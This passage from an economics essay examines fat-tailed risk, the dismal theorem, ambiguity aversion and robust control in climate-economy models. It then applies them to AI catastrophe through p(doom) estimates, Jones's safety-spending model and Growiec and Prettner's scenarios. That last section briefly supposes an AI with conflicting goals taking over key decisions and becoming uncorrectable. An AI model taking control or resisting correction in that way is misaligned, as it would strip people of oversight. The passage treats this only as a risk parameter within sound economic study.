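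Weitzman gives a numerical example with a one-off catastrophe and no tail. If λ is 1,000 and the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5%, society would give up 83% of its consumption to avoid it. With the same formula and a λ of 100, it would give up 33%. Weitzman regards this dependence on λ, which can barely be measured, as the real problem, and thinks replacing infinity with a large finite number does not solve it.

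### Objections to the theorem

Society needn't give up everything to secure future consumption, even if the first guaranteed unit is infinitely valuable. Millner relates this objection from Horowitz, Lange and Karp, and shows that if people can transfer consumption to the future with certainty, the best transfer is less than everything they have. Suppose that future consumption is zero with probability 0.1% and otherwise the same as today's, that η is 2, and that the future counts as much as the present. The first unit transferred is infinitely valuable, but the best transfer is only about 6% of today's consumption, because a small reserve prevents most of the loss of welfare from having nothing.

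Millner doubts that climate policy can offer such a guarantee, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that a catastrophe is conceivable under many levels of abatement. If abatement only changes the probabilities, the condition on g, γ and η applies to each policy separately. If every policy fails the condition, the value of abatement is infinite under all of them. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, also objects that the theorem does not include policy. He points out that a danger nobody can reduce gives no reason to act, however fat its tail.

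Nordhaus also disputes how Weitzman estimated the tail. Weitzman averaged the upper percentiles of 22 studies of climate sensitivity and added an allowance for carbon released from thawing soils and similar sources. He arrived at a 5% chance of more than 10 °C of warming, and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, after a doubling of greenhouse gases. Nordhaus objects that averaging percentiles is correct only if all the studies use exactly the same data. They share some of their data, so the right answer probably lies between treating them as independent and treating them as a single study.

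Nordhaus then uses an Antarctic ice core to look for an upper limit on climate sensitivity. Over the past 400,000 years, carbon dioxide warmed the planet and warming released more carbon dioxide, so the raw relation between the two overstates the effect of the gas. That relation gives about 11 °C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, and he suggests cutting the distribution off at around 12 °C. Millner adds, on physical grounds, that high sensitivities take much longer to show their full effect, and that in a simple model warming by any given date has a ceiling.

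Limiting temperature does not necessarily limit losses, however. DICE's damage function leaves some consumption at any temperature, even, as Millner remarks, at the boiling point of blood. But if consumption instead fell to zero at some finite temperature, and the world had any chance of reaching it, expected utility would be minus infinity for every η of 1 or more, even without a fat tail.

Historical disasters offer a more direct check. Nordhaus collected falls in output per person across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and fitted a Pareto distribution to the worst of them. Using a round value of 3 for its exponent, he concludes that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if relative risk aversion were at least 4, a level he considers higher than people normally show.

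The threshold should be 3. Nordhaus's formula uses the exponent of the probability density, while his estimates are slopes of the cumulative distribution, which are higher by one. The threshold therefore equals the estimated slope, which is about 4.2 for all the disasters but only 2.3 or 2.4, with wide margins of error, for the very largest. The evidence is less reassuring than he suggests, though it concerns single countries such as Liberia, which could trade with the rest of the world and get help from it.

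The choice of prior is also open to dispute. Millner notes that the maximum-entropy principle, another standard way of representing ignorance, gives an exponential prior for s, and he concludes that the resulting forecast is thin-tailed. But if growth is normally distributed, the average price is still infinite, because the price for a given s contains e^(η²s²/2), which rises faster than any exponential prior falls.

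### Limits on how bad a catastrophe can be

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts for the sake of argument that the tail may be fat but rejects infinite marginal utility. He compares exponential and Pareto distributions for warming, both with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. He assumes that consumption is 1/(1 + T), that η is 2, and that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. The table, computed from his formulas, shows expected marginal utility, which determines the value of a small reduction in warming.

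| Marginal utility stops rising at | Exponential (thin tail) | Pareto (fat tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 °C | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 15 °C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a limit at 5 °C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more abatement, because it makes warming of 2 or 3 °C more likely. Pindyck's damage function halves consumption at 1 °C, so the numbers are only illustrative, but the reversal doesn't depend on that function. Two distributions that agree at one point must differ elsewhere, and once losses have a limit, the middle of the distribution can matter more than the tail.

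Pindyck concludes that a large enough loss with a large enough probability justifies insurance against catastrophe, even without a fat tail. He adds that climate change competes with other threats for society's resources. If society would pay 10% of output to avoid each of twelve catastrophes considered alone, it still can't pay 120% to avoid them all, so the amount it would pay to avoid each one must fall.

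Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2023), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, derive a strict climate policy without assuming fat tails or ambiguity aversion. Their planner faces a finite number of possible futures and gives equal weight to three damage functions. In their preferred version, the carbon price starts high and then falls, and warming is about 1.5 °C in 2100. They attribute the strict early action to the risk of high long-run damages, although the near-term price varies more with the discount rate than with anything else they tested.

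If utility is bounded, the value of avoiding a catastrophic risk is finite, but it can still be large. Under Weitzman's own bounded utility function, it is worth giving up 83% of consumption to avoid a 0.5% risk. Millner proposes a smooth alternative in which relative risk aversion falls to zero as consumption does. The parameter ν sets how bad zero consumption is. In a fat-tailed example, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 lowers the price of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million, while the exact value of ν above 1 has little effect.

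Millner also invokes a theorem that events of sufficiently small probability do not affect choices between policies if utility has a limit. That threshold depends on the limit, and it is lower when the worst outcome is worse. Choosing ν or λ is an ethical judgement about how bad the end of a civilisation would be. Millner shows that surveys of individuals may not settle it, because even if everyone's utility has a limit, the total can be infinitely negative when a few people are extremely risk-averse.

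### What a fat tail leaves for ambiguity aversion

In Weitzman's model, each possible value of s is a separate probability model, and expected utility is finite under every one of them. With η above 1 and no floor under consumption, the average of these expected utilities is minus infinity. A concave φ can only lower the planner's valuation relative to that average, which is already minus infinity, so ambiguity aversion adds nothing. Weitzman suggests that his theorem may make a separate postulate of ambiguity aversion unnecessary, since expected utility can already explain why people fear unknown probabilities more than known ones.

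With a floor, ambiguity aversion can have some effect, but not much if the loss is extreme. Suppose the 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe is the average of two equally weighted models, one at 0.1% and the other at 0.9%. With a λ of 1,000, an expected-utility planner would give up 83% of consumption to eliminate the danger. A maxmin planner, who considers only the 0.9%, would give up 90%. The probability in the worst model is almost twice the average, but the share given up rises by less than a tenth because so little consumption is left.

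### When the multiplier formula breaks down

Multiplier preferences run into trouble with fat tails sooner than expected utility does. Let X be the utility that a bad outcome costs. The formula values a policy at

−θ log E[e^(X/θ)],

so it needs a finite average of e^(X/θ), while expected utility needs only a finite average of X. By Weitzman's definition, a fat tail is one for which such exponential averages are infinite. If X has a fat tail, the value of the policy is therefore minus infinity for every finite θ, and the slightest worry about a wrong model overwhelms everything else.

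The imagined opponent can cause this because the relative entropy penalty for distorting the probabilities of rare events is small. Suppose that the chance of a loss greater than x is 1/x³ for x above 1. The average loss is 1.5, so expected utility is finite. With θ = 1, moving 1% of probability to losses above 1,000 incurs a penalty of about 0.15 and raises the expected loss by more than 10. Moving it to losses above a million incurs a penalty of about 0.36 and raises the expected loss by more than 10,000. The harm grows in proportion to the loss, but the penalty grows only with its logarithm. Replacing the penalty with a cap on relative entropy doesn't help, because the opponent can move a slightly smaller probability to much larger losses.

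Standard assumptions are enough to cause the breakdown. If log consumption is normal with a known variance and relative risk aversion is 2, expected utility is finite, but the utility loss is log-normal. That distribution has a fat tail, so the multiplier formula gives minus infinity for every θ. With logarithmic utility, which Barnett and colleagues use, the same distribution of consumption makes the loss normal, and the formula gives a finite answer.

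Logarithmic utility doesn't always help. If the chance that consumption falls below a small share c of its normal level is proportional to c⁴, which roughly fits the historical disasters, the formula is finite only for θ above 0.25. The θ of 0.1 in the earlier catastrophe example would be too low. Setting a minimum level of consumption removes the infinity, but when θ is small, the result depends largely on the minimum chosen.

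## Choosing the degree of ambiguity aversion

The planner in a climate-economy model is imaginary, so economists cannot observe how averse to ambiguity it is. Instead, they take a value estimated from laboratory bets or share prices, or they calculate how pessimistic a model can be before it would clearly conflict with data. The closest thing to direct evidence is a field experiment by Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti at the 2015 Paris climate conference. Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen cite it for the finding that policymakers are generally ambiguity-averse, but that finding alone doesn't show how strong their aversion is.

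### A premium from the laboratory

Millner and colleagues used 10 as their representative value of ξ, taking it from the top of a range of 5 to 10. That range comes from a thought experiment in *Socially efficient discounting under ambiguity aversion*, by Gierlinger and Gollier (2010).

Suppose the economy will either grow by 20% over the next ten years or not grow at all. The chance of growth is unknown, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. A planner with risk aversion of 2 and no ambiguity aversion finds this prospect as good as certain growth of 9.1%. To choose how far ambiguity aversion should lower that figure, Gierlinger and Gollier used Colin Camerer's 1999 survey of experiments, which reported that people give up about 10% of a bet's expected value to avoid this kind of ambiguity. Expected growth here is 10%, so ambiguity aversion should subtract about one percentage point,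 leaving about 8%. Gierlinger and Gollier read off a chart that a ξ between 5 and 10 gives roughly this result.

Their assumptions also allow an exact calculation. The certain growth rate g that is as good as the bet satisfies

(1 + g)^−(1+ξ) = 6 [1 − (5/6)^(ξ+2)] / (ξ + 2).

The last column of the table gives the known chance of 20% growth that the planner would accept in place of the unknown one.

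| ξ | Equally good certain growth | Premium, as a share of expected growth | Equally good known chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 7% | 46% |
| 7 | 8.1% | 10% | 45% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 14% | 43% |
| 50 | 4.3% | 48% | 25% |
| Infinite (maxmin) | 0% | 91% | 0% |

Camerer's 10% therefore corresponds to a ξ of about 7. Millner and colleagues' charts go up to a ξ of 50, at which a planner would swap the unknown chance for a known chance of one in four. Such a planner is far more cautious than the typical person in the experiments.

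Even the range from 5 to 10 is wide enough to change policy. Gierlinger and Gollier calculate discount rates for an economy whose trend growth is uncertain, with a 95% chance of lying between 0% and 4%. For a benefit 30 years away, the rate is 4.98% without ambiguity aversion, 2.73% with a ξ of 5 and 0.48% with a ξ of 10. Raising ξ from 5 to 10 nearly doubles the present value of that benefit.

The experiments support the direction of the effect. Camerer and Weber (1992), in *Recent developments in modeling preferences*, reviewed evidence that people prefer to bet on events they know more about, even when they consider the events equally likely. The size of the effect is harder to apply to climate policy, because laboratory bets involve small sums and Gierlinger and Gollier's bet involves a sixth of the richer world's output. Suppose someone who consumes $50,000 a year gives up 10% of the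 expected value of an ambiguous $100 bet to avoid taking it. The stakes are only 0.2% of consumption, so winning or losing hardly changes utility, and ξ has to be about 600 in the same formula to produce that premium. A planner with a ξ of 600 would value the growth bet at only 0.8% of certain growth, close to the maxmin answer. Gierlinger and Gollier in effect assume that the 10% premium stays the same whatever the stakes.

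They also apply it to an even chance of a gain. Climate policy mostly concerns small chances of large losses, and the calibration doesn't show that people would pay the same premium when facing those.

### A coefficient from share prices

Shares have historically earned much more than safe bonds, and the standard model of investors can explain the gap only with an implausibly high level of risk aversion. *Ambiguity, Learning, and Asset Returns*, by Ju and Miao (2009), explains it with ambiguity aversion. In their model, the economy switches between booms and recessions, and investors must infer the current state from past data. Ambiguity-averse investors give extra weight to the possibility of a recession, so they demand a higher return on shares. The calibrated model matches the average return on safe bonds and both the average and the volatility of the extra return on shares.

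Millner and colleagues quote the resulting coefficient, 8.864, as roughly consistent with the range of 5 to 10. The coefficient and the range are on different scales, because Ju and Miao define ambiguity aversion in terms of consumption and Gierlinger and Gollier define it in terms of utility. At a risk aversion of 2, 8.864 converts to a ξ of 6.9. That implies a premium of 10.0% on the growth bet, the same as Camerer's figure.

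We should not read much into the match, although it is striking. In their slides *Does Smooth Ambiguity Matter for Asset Pricing?*, Gallant, Jahan-Parvar and Liu (2018) point out that existing studies of ambiguity and asset prices used only calibration. In calibration, economists choose a coefficient that makes the model reproduce a few features of the data, which does not test whether ambiguity aversion causes those features. Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen mention rare economic disasters as another partial explanation for the high return on shares. To the extent that such explanations are right, ambiguity aversion explains less of the return, and the coefficient should be lower.

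### Why 10, 50 and 80 are not comparable

As an earlier section explained, a consumption coefficient equals η + ξ(η − 1), where η is risk aversion. Planners with very different values of η and ξ can therefore have the same coefficient.

| Risk aversion | Consumption coefficient equivalent to a ξ of 10 | ξ equivalent to a consumption coefficient of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 89 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 |
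| 5 | 45 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

At a risk aversion of 2, the choice of scale makes little difference to large coefficients. Lemoine and Traeger's 50 becomes a ξ of 48, and Jensen and Traeger's 80 would become 78, which implies a premium of 58% on the growth bet. So a low coefficient cannot explain why those two studies found small effects, at least if a one-off bet is the right test. At other levels of risk aversion, the scale matters a great deal. In Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni's study, a coefficient of 10 means strong ambiguity aversion when risk aversion is 1 and none when risk aversion is 10.

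Millner and colleagues note that the value of ξ also depends on how the economist writes the utility function. With a risk aversion of 2, utility is usually −1/c, where c is consumption. Writing it as −1/c − 1 changes no choice between gambles with known odds, but it shrinks the proportional differences in utility to which ξ applies. In the earlier example, where two models predict consumption of 1 and 0.8, a ξ of 10 would then multiply the pessimistic model's relative weight by 3.2 instead of 9.3.

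Experimental coefficients are also hard to apply to climate models because the time scales differ. A laboratory bet ends within minutes, while the predictions of rival climate models may take decades to diverge. Earlier sections showed that the length of a model's time step changes how much caution a coefficient implies. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, by Hansen and Miao (2018), shows how to rescale the coefficients so that they keep their effect as the time step shrinks to zero. A coefficient taken from experiments doesn't include this adjustment, and the experiments don't show how large the adjustment should be.

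Papers would be easier to compare if each reported the premium its planner would pay on a standard bet and how long the bet takes to settle.

### Detection-error probabilities

Robust control needs a different number, either the penalty θ on distorting the baseline model or a cap on the distortion. In 2003, Evan Anderson, Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed choosing it with a statistical test. The economist picks a value of θ, works out the worst-case model it implies, and simulates many histories of, say, 100 years from both that model and the baseline. For each history, a statistician who doesn't know which model produced it picks the one under which it is more likely. The *detection-error probability* is the average of how often the statistician picks the worst-case model when the baseline is true and how often the statistician picks the baseline when the worst-case model is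 true.

If the models are identical, the statistician can only guess, and the probability of error is 50%. If the probability of error is close to zero, the planner is worrying about a model that data would easily rule out. The economist adjusts θ until this probability looks reasonable.

The simplest case is a yearly random shock with a normal distribution, whose mean the imagined opponent shifts by d standard deviations. After N years, the detection-error probability is

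Φ(−d√N / 2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift of half a standard deviation gives an error rate of 0.6% after a century of data but 21% after a decade. With less data, the same error rate therefore permits a larger distortion. This makes sense for a planner who wants to guard against every model that the evidence cannot exclude, but for rare events the limit almost disappears.

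Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening in any year under the baseline and a 20% chance under the distorted model. After 100 years, the statistician picks the wrong model about 8% of the time. Now suppose the yearly chances are 0.01% and 0.1%. A century will most likely pass without a disaster under either model, so the error rate is 46%. By this test, making a rare catastrophe ten times as likely hardly counts as a distortion. Other evidence, such as the physics of ice sheets, might rule out the higher figure, but that evidence doesn't enter the test.

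### Ambiguity about climate disasters

Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen used detection-error probabilities to calibrate the model behind their large effect. Warming in the model causes sudden disasters, each of which permanently destroys part of the world's consumption. In one version, the yearly chance of a disaster is 4% per degree of warming, and a disaster destroys 1.6% of consumption on average. In the other, disasters are half as frequent and twice as large. Emissions follow the baseline of the 2016 version of DICE, with no climate policy at any time, and warming reaches 3.87 °C in 2100.

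The planner is unsure how often disasters will strike and how large they will be, so it applies the maxmin rule to all models within a certain relative entropy of the baseline. Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen set that limit at 0.1 per expected disaster, which gives detection-error probabilities of about 25% and 32% over 100 years. (They attach the 25% to the rarer disasters, but this contradicts their remark that fewer disasters make the models harder to tell apart, so they have probably swapped the two figures.) They consider both probabilities far enough from 50% and from zero. A much larger or smaller limit could meet that standard too.

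In the version with frequent disasters, the worst model within the limit has 30% more disasters than the baseline, and each destroys 2.1% of consumption instead of 1.6%. Expected damage is therefore about 72% higher. This increase is the direct effect of ambiguity aversion, and it raises the social cost of carbon.

The other effect works through the discount rate. In this model, damage grows in proportion to consumption, and the planner discounts it at the rate

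ρ = δ + (1/ε − 1) g,

where δ is the discount rate on utility and g is expected growth after deductions for risk and ambiguity. The *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, ε, measures how readily people move consumption from one period to another. When ε is 1, g drops out and ambiguity aversion has no effect on discounting. When ε is above 1, a gloomier view of growth raises the discount rate and makes future damage count for less. When it is below 1, the discount rate falls and the two effects reinforce each other.

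Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen set ε to 1.5, a common value in finance, so the effects oppose each other. The discounting effect is small. At 3 °C of warming, ambiguity aversion lowers g by about 0.16 percentage points, which raises the discount rate by about 0.05 points. The table gives the social cost of carbon in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, with risk aversion set to 5 throughout.

| ε | Disasters | No ambiguity aversion | With ambiguity aversion | Increase |
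|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frequent, small | $52 | $92 | 77% |
| 1 | Rarer, larger | $57 | $104 | 82% |
| 1.5 | Frequent, small | $98 | $163 | 66% |
| 1.5 | Rarer, larger | $107 | $181 | 69% |

The increases are almost the same, 65% and 69%, when emissions rise and fall with the economy. In their conclusion, Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen attribute an increase of up to 91% to ambiguity aversion, but that figure also includes the effect of risk aversion.

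They suggest that Lemoine and Traeger found a much smaller effect because ambiguity in that study affects damages only indirectly, through the climate system, and because the study ties risk aversion to ε. They also acknowledge that the maxmin rule helps explain why ambiguity aversion matters so much more than risk aversion in their results. The rule changes the expected damage itself, while risk aversion changes only how the planner values that damage.

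When ε is 1, the percentage increase in the social cost of carbon equals the percentage increase in risk-adjusted expected damage from the baseline to the worst model. The entropy limit determines that increase, so the headline result largely follows from the calibration. In the worst model, each degree of warming reduces growth by about 0.11 percentage points a year, compared with 0.064 in the baseline. This is not extreme, since Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen list other published calibrations that run from 0.026 to 0.14. An expected-utility planner who trusted the highest of them would set a higher carbon price than the ambiguity-averse planner.

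The limit also matters more than which parameters are ambiguous. When the planner is also unsure about climate sensitivity, the social cost of carbon rises by only 5% if the limit stays the same, because the opponent has to spread the same amount of distortion over more parameters. Raising the limit by half adds another 10%.

### Should the number be zero?

A committed Bayesian would say that the right coefficient of ambiguity aversion for public policy is zero, however people behave in experiments. One reason is that an ambiguity-averse planner may abandon its own plans as evidence arrives. Recursive rules prevent this, but a planner who follows them can still prefer to remain ignorant.

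Suppose the prize is $90 in the earlier game with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, where yellow always wins. A maxmin player who must bet without hearing whether the ball is yellow chooses black and has an expected gain of exactly $60. A player who hears "not yellow" first will switch to red, which lowers the worst-case expected gain to $30. A player who foresees the switch would therefore pay up to $30 to avoid hearing the announcement. An expected-utility maximiser would never pay to avoid free information, because they can always ignore it. A rule that can treat new measurements as harmful is an awkward basis for climate policy.

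*Should climate policy account for ambiguity?* (Heal and Millner, 2015) gives the fullest defence of ambiguity aversion in this setting. It builds on a 2009 article by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, who asked readers for the probability that the US president six years later would be a Democrat. A Bayesian must be able to give a figure such as 62.4% or 53.7%. Gilboa and colleagues objected that choosing one would be "akin to pretending that we know something that we don't", and that the Bayesian framework does not allow the answer "I'm not so sure".

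Heal and Millner accept that each of Savage's axioms, including the sure-thing principle, is attractive on its own. But anyone who follows all of them must act as if they had a precise probability for every event, however little they know. Heal and Millner argue that axioms should also be judged by what they imply in practice, and that a set of axioms can suit some decisions and not others. They would keep expected utility for private choices, public choices with small effects, and cases where good data supply the probabilities.

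They contrast climate policy with election forecasting. A forecaster can combine many polls into one probability because each pollster's past accuracy shows how much weight to give its polls. Climate-economy models have no comparable record, because the world has warmed only a little so far and modellers have to assume much of what drives the models, such as future productivity.

This is a good argument against false precision, but it does not lead directly to ambiguity aversion. A planner can lack a single set of probabilities without penalising disagreement between models. In the 1980s, Truman Bewley proposed a rule that ranks one option above another only if it is better under every plausible distribution, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. Heal and Millner find this too conservative, since one contrary distribution in a thousand is enough to prevent a ranking. That is a practical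 problem for a planner who has to decide, but the need to decide doesn't by itself show that the planner should give extra weight to the pessimistic models.

Millner and colleagues also say they are uneasy that their rule still needs a weight for every model. If nobody can justify those weights either, the planner may need weights over the possible weights, and so on without end.

Heal and Millner argue that a government may reasonably reject expected utility when it cannot validate its models and the stakes are very high. They also call it a "defensible view" that people should accept the difficulty of specifying probabilities for the sake of consistency, and they say the same choice would be perfectly rational in Ellsberg's own examples.

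A government that accepts this claim still has no particular reason to adopt Camerer's 10%, which describes how people bet. If those people are making a mistake, public policy should not copy it. If they are responding sensibly to poor information, the appropriate premium presumably depends on how poor the information is, and the gaps in what people know about an urn are much simpler than the gaps in what we know about the climate in 2150. Heal and Millner's argument can justify a coefficient above zero, but they do not say how large it should be.

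## Ambiguity-based arguments and economic models of AI catastrophe

The climate results suggest an argument by analogy for precaution about AI:

1. Informed people disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and nobody can show whose estimate is right.
2. A government may reasonably be averse to this ambiguity, over and above ordinary risk.
3. In climate-economy models, ambiguity aversion raises abatement.
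4. AI safety spending, or slower AI development, reduces the danger from AI in much the way that abatement reduces the danger from warming.
5. Ambiguity aversion should therefore raise safety spending or slow development.

The climate literature directly supports only the claim that ambiguity aversion justifies more abatement, and only where the ambiguity is mainly about damage that abatement reliably reduces. It mostly assumes that ambiguity aversion is reasonable. Heal and Millner's defence of that assumption would carry over to AI, since nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes either. The climate models can't show how much AI experts disagree or whether safety work resembles abatement. The argument also implies only that an ambiguity-averse government should spend more than an expected-utility planner would, which might still be very little.

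Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists published estimates from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95% (the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a 2023 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100. Different definitions and time horizons probably explain some of the spread among public figures, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

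Few people argue through all five steps, and policy proposals tend to go straight from uncertainty to precaution. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that governments should set conservative limits on AI development because nobody can reliably predict when systems will develop dangerous capabilities. It also argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate global enforcement. The second argument doesn't depend on ambiguity aversion, because a known 10% chance would support it equally well.

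Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, is more cautious in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury. He says that Knightian uncertainty makes expected values harder to apply to extinction, but he keeps cost–benefit analysis as a disciplined way to assess the size of the loss.

### Sunstein on worst cases

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks when regulators should avoid the worst case. Under *pure* uncertainty, they can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign any probabilities. Under *bounded* uncertainty, they know only a range for a probability, such as 1% to 5%. The maximin rule compares only the options' worst outcomes. It is equivalent to the climate models' maxmin rule when the set of probabilities includes every conceivable one, while bounded uncertainty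 corresponds to a narrower set.

Sunstein starts from three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set for using maximin, and that Stephen Gardiner later turned into a precautionary principle. The conditions are that reliable probabilities are missing, the chooser cares little about the gains that caution gives up, and the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic.

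Sunstein discusses four objections to the maximin rule. The first is that the rule is trivial, because anyone would remove a possible catastrophe if doing so cost almost nothing, whereas real precautions are expensive. The second is that maximin implies infinite risk aversion. Sunstein rejects this because it presupposes probabilities that nobody has under pure uncertainty. The third is that uncertainty doesn't exist, because people's choices reveal subjective probabilities. Sunstein replies that the choices of his two Labradors reveal them too, and that this doesn't make the probabilities well founded. The fourth, which Sunstein considers the strongest, is that pure uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually put some bounds on a probability.

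Sunstein argues that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and caution doesn't require giving up too much. AI meets the first condition but not obviously the others. He warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also forfeit extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and that the best cases may include "miracles". A society that paid to eliminate every conceivable catastrophe might also have nothing left to spend on preventing smaller but more likely harms. Yet he concludes that strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He doesn't think decision theory can determine how strong those measures should be.

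Pure maximin also gives no reason to reduce the probability of extinction unless a policy eliminates the risk entirely. If extinction remains possible, the worst outcome is the same whether society spends nothing on safety or a great deal. Maximin could therefore support a ban that was certain to work, but not a research programme that might help. Limiting the probability of extinction to a range avoids this problem, because a policy can then lower the highest probability in that range.

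### Safety work that may be unnecessary or ineffective

Ambiguity aversion can also count against safety work. A rule called *α-maxmin* shows this with very little machinery. It values an option at

α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility),

where both are taken over the set of plausible probabilities. An α of 1 gives the ordinary maxmin rule, and an α of 0 considers only the most favourable probabilities.

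Suppose a donor can support either AI safety or a local charity. The charity certainly does 1 unit of good, and humanity's survival is worth 100 units. First, assume that the safety work is certain to prevent an AI catastrophe, but the donor knows only that the probability of one is between 0 and 2%. Funding safety then guarantees 100 units, while funding the charity yields an expected 99 to 101. Any donor with an α above one half chooses safety.

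Now assume that a catastrophe is certain unless the safety work succeeds, and that the work's chance of success lies between 0 and 2%. Funding safety yields an expected 0 to 2 units, while the charity yields exactly 1. Any donor with an α above one half chooses the charity.

Ambiguity aversion favours safety work when people doubt whether it is needed and counts against it when they doubt whether it works, although the stakes and the range of probabilities are the same in both cases. The climate models contain the same reversal. People who expect an AI catastrophe often also think that aligning advanced AI with human interests is very difficult, so both doubts are present.

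### Jones's estimate of safety spending

Most economic models of AI catastrophe use expected utility, and in several of them expected utility alone justifies heavy spending. If those models are right, a government hardly needs ambiguity aversion as a reason to act.

The best known is by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. A representative person chooses what share *s* of income to spend on safety each year for T years. AI then either kills everyone or never threatens them again. In slightly changed notation, the chance of extinction is

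δ(s) = δ₀ × [1 − κ + κ(1 − q)^(Ts)].

Here δ₀ is the risk without safety spending, κ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and q is the share of the removable part that spending a full year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, κ and q are both one half, and T is ten years. Nobody has measured κ or q, and Jones tries a wide range of values for both.

Jones takes the value of survival from US regulators, who value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person. The $10 million is about 180 times average annual consumption, which Jones lowers to roughly 120 times to account for discounting and the ten years of life before the danger arrives. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

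Jones finds that the best level of safety spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. It stays above 5% when any one assumption changes, for example when spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, or when a life is worth $5 million. Jones also draws the main parameters at random ten million times, with δ₀ between 0 and 2%:

| | Baseline | One future generation counted | δ₀ between 0 and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
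| Average best spending, share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Draws in which the best spending is zero | 33% | 15% | 13% |
| Draws in which it is at least 1% of GDP | 65% | 84% | 87% |

Jones concludes from these results that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. He later told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that the right amount is far above current spending.

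In each random draw, the planner knows all the parameters and chooses the best spending for them. Jones then averages the answers. This shows how sensitive the best spending is to the parameters, but it doesn't model a decision under uncertainty, because a real government has to choose before it knows them. By Jones's formula, an expected-utility planner who didn't know the parameters would spend between 10% and 11% of GDP, because the cases in which spending is very valuable count for more than those in which it is useless. Neither calculation includes ambiguity aversion.

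### Ten years of spending

More seriously, the March 2025 version of Jones's paper undercounts the cost of safety spending. People pay for ten years, but the formula counts only one year of the resulting loss of utility.

The baseline result shows the error. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income, but lowering the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67% is worth only about 0.4 years' income at Jones's value of life.

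If the calculation includes the cost of all ten years of spending, the first dollar spent on safety yields about 42 cents of benefit, and the best level of spending is zero. It is also zero in all of Jones's variations that change one assumption at a time, except the one that counts a future generation, where it is 2.7% of GDP. By a rough calculation, some spending would be worthwhile in only about 15% of the baseline draws, instead of 67%.

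A higher risk would justify more spending. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, an initial risk of about 2.6% would justify spending 1% of GDP a year, and a risk of 10% would justify spending 15.8%. Jones chose the 1% risk as a conservative figure. In the survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although those answers were not limited to the next decade. Expected utility can therefore still support large spending, but the probability of catastrophe matters much more than Jones's results suggest.

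### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Jones takes AI development as given, while Growiec and Prettner also ask whether a benevolent planner should develop it at all. They consider transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, and divide the future into four steps:

- transformative AI arrives, with probability p₁
- it takes over the most important decisions, with probability p₂
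- its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, with probability p₃
- if they don't, the AI later goes wrong and cannot be corrected, with probability p₄.

The probability of doom, which includes permanent human disempowerment as well as extinction, is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Setting every step to 50% gives a total of 19%. So people can disagree about the total because they disagree about different steps. Growiec and Prettner choose the probabilities for each step themselves to match the estimates of public figures, and warn readers not to attribute those probabilities to the people concerned.

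Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year in their model. If an AI with the right goals takes over, it might grow by 30%. If an AI with the wrong goals does, everyone may die at once. With W₀ for welfare without a takeover and W_A for welfare under a well-behaved AI, the planner accepts a chance of immediate extinction up to

1 − W₀/W_A.

In their preferred case, with relative risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, that limit is 0.28%. If extinction is eventually certain, the planner accepts the takeover only when extinction is at least 196 years away. With risk aversion of 0.7, the planner values the promised growth so highly that it accepts almost any chance of immediate extinction.

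These limits depend on the level of consumption at which life is no better than death, which the model needs because Growiec and Prettner set the utility of death at zero. Their tables imply that this level is about one 47,000th of today's consumption. With risk aversion above 1, life today is then already close to the maximum possible utility, so extra consumption adds almost nothing and almost any risk of extinction looks unacceptable.

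The table shows the value of a year of life that this assumption implies, in years of consumption. The last column recalculates the limit using a value of six, which is the approximate figure in Lashkari (2025), *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of slides by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. (The title slide is misdated 2023.)

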